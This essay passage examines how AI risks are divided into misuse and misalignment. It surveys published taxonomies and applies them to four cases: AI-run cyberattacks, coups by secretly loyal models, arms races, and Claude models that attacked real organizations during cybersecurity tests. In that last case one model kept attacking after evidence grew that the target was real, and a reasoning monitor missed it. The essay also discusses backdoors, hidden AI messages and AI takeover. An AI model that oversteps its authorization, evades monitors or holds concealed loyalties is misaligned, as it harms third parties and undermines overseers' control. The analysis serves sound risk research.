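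Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected other people's classifications to see how they compare. By March 2025 their database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. They recorded whether each document blamed people or an AI, and whether it presented the harm as intentional:

| Who or what causes the risk | Share | Whether it is intentional | Share |
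|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | Intentional | 34% |
| An AI system | 41% | Unintentional | 35% |
| Something else, or unclear | 20% | Not clearly specified | 31% |

These are shares of the risks that people have written down, not measures of how likely or serious each kind is. Nearly a third of the entries do not specify intent, so it is a less natural way to divide AI risks than the usual pair of misuse and misalignment suggests. The two halves of the table are also separate. One cannot read the 34 per cent as the share of misuse, because an AI that pursues its own goal and gets the result it expects would also count as intentional.

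When Slattery and colleagues sorted the same risks by subject, 16 per cent fell under "malicious actors and misuse" and 7 per cent under AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours. The other 77 per cent included discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm. Misuse and misalignment are therefore far from covering everything people worry about, though they may dominate discussions of catastrophe.

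The distinction persists partly because reducing one risk can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. An AI that does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think an alignment method could in principle avoid this, and they recommend good governance and technical controls alongside alignment. Anyone choosing between alignment methods needs the distinction, regardless of where it came from.

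### Where else the distinction could have come from

#### Safety and security engineering

Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. The difference matters because an accident does not look for the weakest point. Suppose a system has two independent safeguards, each of which fails by chance once in 100 uses. Both fail together about once in 10,000:

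0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

An attacker who has learned to get past both can do so every time. Testing a system under normal conditions is therefore a poor way to look for attacks, though it is reasonable for finding accidents.

Shah and colleagues follow this logic closely. To test their protection against misuse, they would have a friendly team attack the system. They would give this team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try harder. They rely on ordinary testing to guard against mistakes.

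This tradition explains the division between misuse and mistakes very well. It explains misalignment less well, because a conventional machine has no goals of its own and so cannot oppose its maker. Misalignment required the idea that a program might pursue an objective against its programmer's wishes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been developing that idea since about 2000, though others worked on it too. The 2016 paper also cites a 1994 article by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on how to make software obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm people.

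#### Dual-use biology

Biologists make a similar distinction between "biosafety", which means preventing accidental infections and leaks, and "biosecurity", which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. The same virus can raise both problems, so biologists had already drawn this distinction within one technology, while the early lists drew it between two, separating nanotechnology misuse from flawed superintelligence.

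The influence here is partly documented. Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from the history of dual-use technologies, citing chemistry, biology, cryptography and nuclear technology. They also point to the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA and promoted a pause in some experiments. These passages show where Brundage and colleagues looked for precedents, but they concern how to govern AI rather than how to classify its risks.

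They did not list nanotechnology, even though its best-known advocate attended their workshop. The reason may simply be that they wanted examples of laws and professional norms that had worked or failed, and nobody had yet had to regulate a molecular assembler.

#### The nanotechnology debate itself

The nanotechnology debate could also have influenced the misuse–misalignment distinction directly, rather than through Bostrom's list or the 2008 volume. In his 2000 *Wired* article, Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce "whole new classes of accidents and abuses". His use of both words for all three technologies is closer to the modern distinction than anything in the classifications, which mostly assigned accidents to one technology and abuses to another.

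Joy clearly influenced at least one later author. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". According to the blog post *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, Amodei discusses AI that escapes control in one section and destructive misuse in the next. He calls the misuse section "A surprising and terrible empowerment", which repeats Joy's phrase from 2000, "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

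That phrase is not a coincidence, so it is much better evidence than the shared use of "abuse". It shows that a warning about AI now draws on an argument from the nanotechnology debate, that new technology will let a few people do what once took a state. But it doesn't show that Amodei learned from Joy to separate misuse from loss of control. He had already co-written a paper about accidents in 2016 and one about attackers in 2018, and neither cites Joy.

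### What the early lists could have fixed

The early lists did not invent the distinction. Drexler and his colleagues had separated accidents from abuse by 1991, and other fields had done so independently.

"Produce" could also mean that the lists made the distinction standard for AI. The 2016 and 2018 papers are more likely to have done that. They apply the distinction directly to AI, and they were written by people who went on to lead companies and research teams. They also give their own reasons for it, which a reader can follow without having heard of Bostrom's "bangs". None of the 32 people who wrote the two papers contributed to the 2008 volume.

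A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that the early texts may have encouraged people to think of advanced AI mainly as a source of accidents, and so to neglect what its owners or thieves might do with it. Yudkowsky's chapter emphasized accidents, and Brundage and colleagues complained in 2018 that "less attention has historically been paid" to malicious uses of AI. If the lists had this effect, they delayed the modern distinction instead of producing it.

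It is hard to establish even that these classifications contributed to the distinction. When Brundage and his co-authors described earlier work, they mentioned research on biased algorithms as well as AI safety, and researchers studying biased algorithms would have ignored terrorists without Yudkowsky's influence. The AI systems of 2008 were also of little use to attackers, so researchers may have started writing about misuse around 2017 simply because the systems had improved enough to be misused.

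The record does support a more ordinary kind of influence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it respectable to worry about machines with the wrong goals, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited both of them in 2016 when it brought a modest version of that worry to machine learning. Bostrom also directed an institute that helped run the 2017 workshop and employed several people who then wrote about malicious use. He probably did more for the misuse half of the distinction by hiring them than by ranking nanotechnology first on a list.

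## Cases that fit neither misuse nor misalignment

Since 2019 several researchers have described disasters that involve neither misuse nor misalignment, or that involve both in ways that are hard to separate. Most want to add to these two categories, though Richard Ngo has proposed dropping them.

### Pressure to act first

According to one prominent account, railways helped cause the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all, so waiting was too dangerous even for leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as their engineers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used this example to criticize dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from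 everything that led up to it. They acknowledged that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's alternative was a "structural perspective", which looks at the incentives people face. Someone worried about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents tries to make an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the danger would be much the same even if one person behaved better. They suggested that asking how a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

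"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses nuclear deterrence as its main example. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and AI might make it much easier to track the submarines and missiles that a country would use to do so. A government that feared losing them might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to protect itself, and the war that followed might not involve any AI systems. Gubrud had earlier made a similar argument about nanotechnology. Bostrom included that argument in his 2002 entry on deliberate misuse, although it didn't fit the category well.

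Competition can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

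But someone switched off that brake, and a firm rule against doing so might have saved a life. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would not have disagreed, since they wanted people to study incentives as well as misuse and accidents. That seems right, because incentives overlap with both categories rather than forming a separate third one. They contribute to many accidents, and also to some misuse if companies in a hurry leave their models poorly protected.

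Studying incentives suggests different remedies. Regulators and courts can make every company within a country bear similar costs for safety, but nobody has that authority between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the machines' speed, but its adversaries could say the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which countries agreed to despite their rivalries.

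### Reckless builders

Uber's engineers did not want anyone to die, but "accident" seems too mild a word for what they did. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) ("x-risk" means existential risk). He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stopped them. He thought calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the people responsible should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also objected to calling it misuse, which suggests a supervillain who planned the outcome. Krueger thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

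Many of the people who replied to Krueger did not think that calling something an accident excused anyone. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident had blamed plenty of people. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on misuse and misalignment, thought that "structural" was the word that excused people. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful.

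Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude the warning was not about them. He himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Byrnes made a stronger case for the distinction itself. If an AI kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted that or did not, and he needed a way to say which he meant. Newcomers often assume he is talking about villains, because a machine that acts against its makers' wishes sounds like science fiction. He said that some still assume this after he has corrected them 25 times. Bensinger added a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI they can't control, the result counts as an accident, because their wishes don't affect what happens.

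Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed on that point and gave an example. In it, two countries go to war, and the generals on each side tell their AI to win, even if it has to kill enemies and bystanders. Together, the two AIs kill everybody. Both AIs did what their designers wanted, and neither country has to be a "bad actor".

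Knowing what an AI's builders wanted is useful even when they were reckless. A reckless company and a careful one would both accept a free method of keeping their AI under control, while someone who wanted to kill everyone would refuse it. If the method is expensive, the reckless company may refuse it too. In that case better engineering would not be enough, and somebody would have to make the company pay for the method.

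### Customers who get what they want

People who are neither malicious nor careless in the usual sense could also cause a disaster. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, began with three definitions. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but it happened through error.

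She then imagined a businessman called Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as companies run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. The AIs' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed, at least nominally. Eventually they put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century companies, leaving the future worthless.

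All three of Grace's categories partly apply. The AIs' values win, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly chose this outcome over a splendid human future in which his business did less well, which sounds like misuse. The legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace argued that the disaster needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this was "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

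Blaming the AIs' goals rather than Bob works only if somebody builds AIs that care about more than their customers do. His purchase would have been harmless if the AIs had cared about humanity's future, but an AI that served Bob perfectly would have no reason to protect a future centuries away that he doesn't value. Bob would be satisfied with it, and the company that sold it to him might be too.

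Bostrom's 2002 classes avoid this argument because they don't depend on who chose the outcome. For the same reason, they wouldn't show whether to regulate Bob, the manufacturer or the AI.

### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to close such gaps by asking who caused the harm, whether they acted together and whether they acted deliberately. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw trees of possible failures. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, then so do the endpoints. Their tree has six of them, which they illustrated mostly with invented stories:

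| Type | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular | Automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people |
| Bigger than expected | Makers who misjudged how far the effects would spread | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | Makers who expected a large benefit | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious |
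| Willful indifference | Makers who ignore the harm | A company keeps a profitable system despite its employees' complaints |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals | Somebody loads a delivery drone with explosives |
| State weaponization | Governments | An army uses drones for mass killing |

The 2010 "flash crash" is a real precedent for the first type. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage, but in the story about automated companies they can't. That story resembles Grace's, with a whole economy in place of Bob. Managers let software take over their jobs because competitors are doing the same. The companies' goals are imperfect copies of human business leaders' goals, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people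 need.

Krueger's reckless companies fit under "willful indifference", but misalignment has no type of its own. A machine with the wrong goals could belong to any of the first four types, depending on how many people built it and what they knew. Critch and Russell still need the idea of misalignment, and under "worse than expected" they discuss how to make an AI serve its user's interests, which they call AI alignment. They need it to explain the email assistant, which learns to worry people because worried users send more of the messages it suggests, though its makers never wanted that.

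Accountability can also be hard to establish. In the story about indifference, outside auditors examine the company's system but can't understand it well enough to prove anything, so the company goes on harming its users. Critch and Russell acknowledged that a complete set of categories need not be useful, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. They thought a classification was worthwhile only if it revealed new risks or suggested remedies. Their classification does both for harms that companies cause together, which the division into misuse and misalignment tends to leave out.

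### When the AI carries out the plan

Richard Ngo, who had researched the subject at OpenAI, argued in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) that misuse and misalignment are becoming hard to tell apart. Someone who uses a tool to do harm is present at every step, but someone who misuses an AI agent gives it an instruction and leaves it to work alone. The agent's behaviour may then look much as it would if the agent had decided on the plan itself.

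Ngo thought that the technical work overlaps as well. A company that monitors its users for signs of abuse can use much of the same equipment to monitor its models. Detecting a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other goals is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted. Secret messages between AIs resemble jailbreaks, in which people find a wording that gets a model to ignore its rules, because both are inputs that make a model do something bad.

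He argued that for governments, it matters more who is behind the harm and how powerful they are. Governments worried about terrorists with biological weapons may want to restrict models that anyone can download. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI anyway, so freely available models might help those defending against it. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

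Ngo proposed talking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He thought outsiders would usually not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge. The term describes a criminal gang with capable agents well, but it is less useful for Bob, who only wants his business to do well, or for two lawful governments in an arms race. This approach also treats the beginning of a plan as unimportant, although the plan may be easiest to prevent then.

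### Four cases

Two recent cases and two possible ones show how much depends on the choice of categories.

The first recent case is a series of attacks by people using AI agents. In November 2025, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the method spread over the following months to suspected state spies, criminals and lone activists. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

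The other recent case has no attacker. Claude models entered real organizations' systems during four cybersecurity tests that were meant to involve only practice attacks. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the three incidents the company then knew about as closer to operational failures. The company thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they kept saying so in their written reasoning.

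By September the company had changed its mind. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, called the behaviour misaligned, and regretted having made such strong claims about what the models believed on the basis of what they said. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence in front of them. The three incidents they studied closely turned out differently:

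- Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorized this.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realized that the internet was real. This may have been luck, since in most of the reruns it carried on.

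Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

The third case is a coup. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. "AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (2025) warns that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might also train models to be secretly loyal to him and to pass this loyalty on to their successors, until some of them controlled weapons. The fourth case, as in Byrnes's example, is an arms race that nobody wants and that ends in war.

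The table sorts the cases by the 2002 classes, the parts of the 2008 volume and the four areas used by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The first two cases are far too small to count as global catastrophes, so their entries in the 2008 column are based only on the intentions behind them.

| Case | 2002 classes | 2008 parts | DeepMind areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attack with AI agents | None | Hostile acts | Misuse |
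| Claude models enter real systems during tests | None | Unintended consequences | Misalignment, or a mistake if the models did not know |
| A small group seizes power with AI | Shriek or crunch if permanent, otherwise none | Hostile acts | Misuse if the plotters are users; unclear if they run the developer |
| An unwanted arms race ends in war | Bang if everyone dies, crunch if the survivors never recover, otherwise none | Hostile acts or unintended consequences | Structural risk |

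The 2002 classes don't cover either of the cases that have already happened, since humanity easily survives a hacked company. The class of the other two depends on the outcome. A coup in one country that collapses after ten years is not an existential disaster. A permanent world takeover is a shriek if it leads to a narrow posthuman world, like the regime Bostrom imagined under the control of the first superintelligence's owners, and a crunch if the plotters stop people from ever becoming posthuman. Bostrom's list had no entry for an AI arms race.

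Every case except the arms race fits under a single heading of the 2008 volume. Nanotechnology arms races were under one heading in the book and the other at the conference. The Claude incidents would count as unintended consequences whether the models were honestly confused or had lied throughout, so that classification is not very informative.

The DeepMind areas distinguish between a confused model and a misaligned one, and they leave both possibilities open here. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but not that the attack was forbidden, while Mythos 5 kept saying that nothing was real and behaved as if it hardly mattered whether that was true. Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that a model that had talked itself into a false belief might still count as misaligned. Anthropic's change of verdict between July and September depended on this question, since the attacks were the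 same.

A coup is the hardest case to place in these areas. If a general uses a model to seize power against its developer's wishes, that is misuse. But if the head of the company does it, neither definition applies, because the model is doing what its developer intended. One could object that the company is more than its head, in which case a secretly loyal model would be misaligned with the company but perfectly aligned with him. It might also be hard to tell whether the leader or the AIs had won. The AIs might keep him in office only while he was useful to them, and under Bensinger's rule his coup would then have been an accident.

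### Why people still need the distinction

The best reason to keep separating misuse from misalignment is that screening users and correcting a model's goals are different work. If everyone involved in the recent cases had meant well, the hacking campaigns would not have happened, but the test incidents still would have, because the testers already meant well.

Anthropic responded differently to the two cases. To deal with the hackers, it had to identify them, disrupt their operations and share what it learned with the authorities and other companies. The test incidents involved no one it could ban. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the models' biased reasoning and found no single cause, but more alignment training reduced the problem. It also rebuilt the situation as a test for newer models. In one version, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about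 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models. These figures provide little information about the people who use Claude, and catching more hackers would not change them.

Ngo was right that some of the work overlaps. Shah and colleagues rely on monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misalignment, and Anthropic says the filters that stop people from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three main test incidents. But the filters were off during the tests, as is normal when testing how well a model can hack. Because the network was also misconfigured, only the model's own judgement could prevent harm. One of the newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to classify everything as simulated.

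Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the two kinds of work can also conflict. The conflict is especially awkward for coups, because an AI that refuses to help its owner seize power has to put something above its owner's orders. If its makers choose that something badly, people may later struggle to correct it.

Screening users would not prevent a coup by the people who run the company, because they would control the screening. Researchers who study such coups want audits that check models for secret loyalties, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Such an audit looks for a hidden goal, and it could be useful whether an executive put the goal there or it arose in training without anyone's knowledge.
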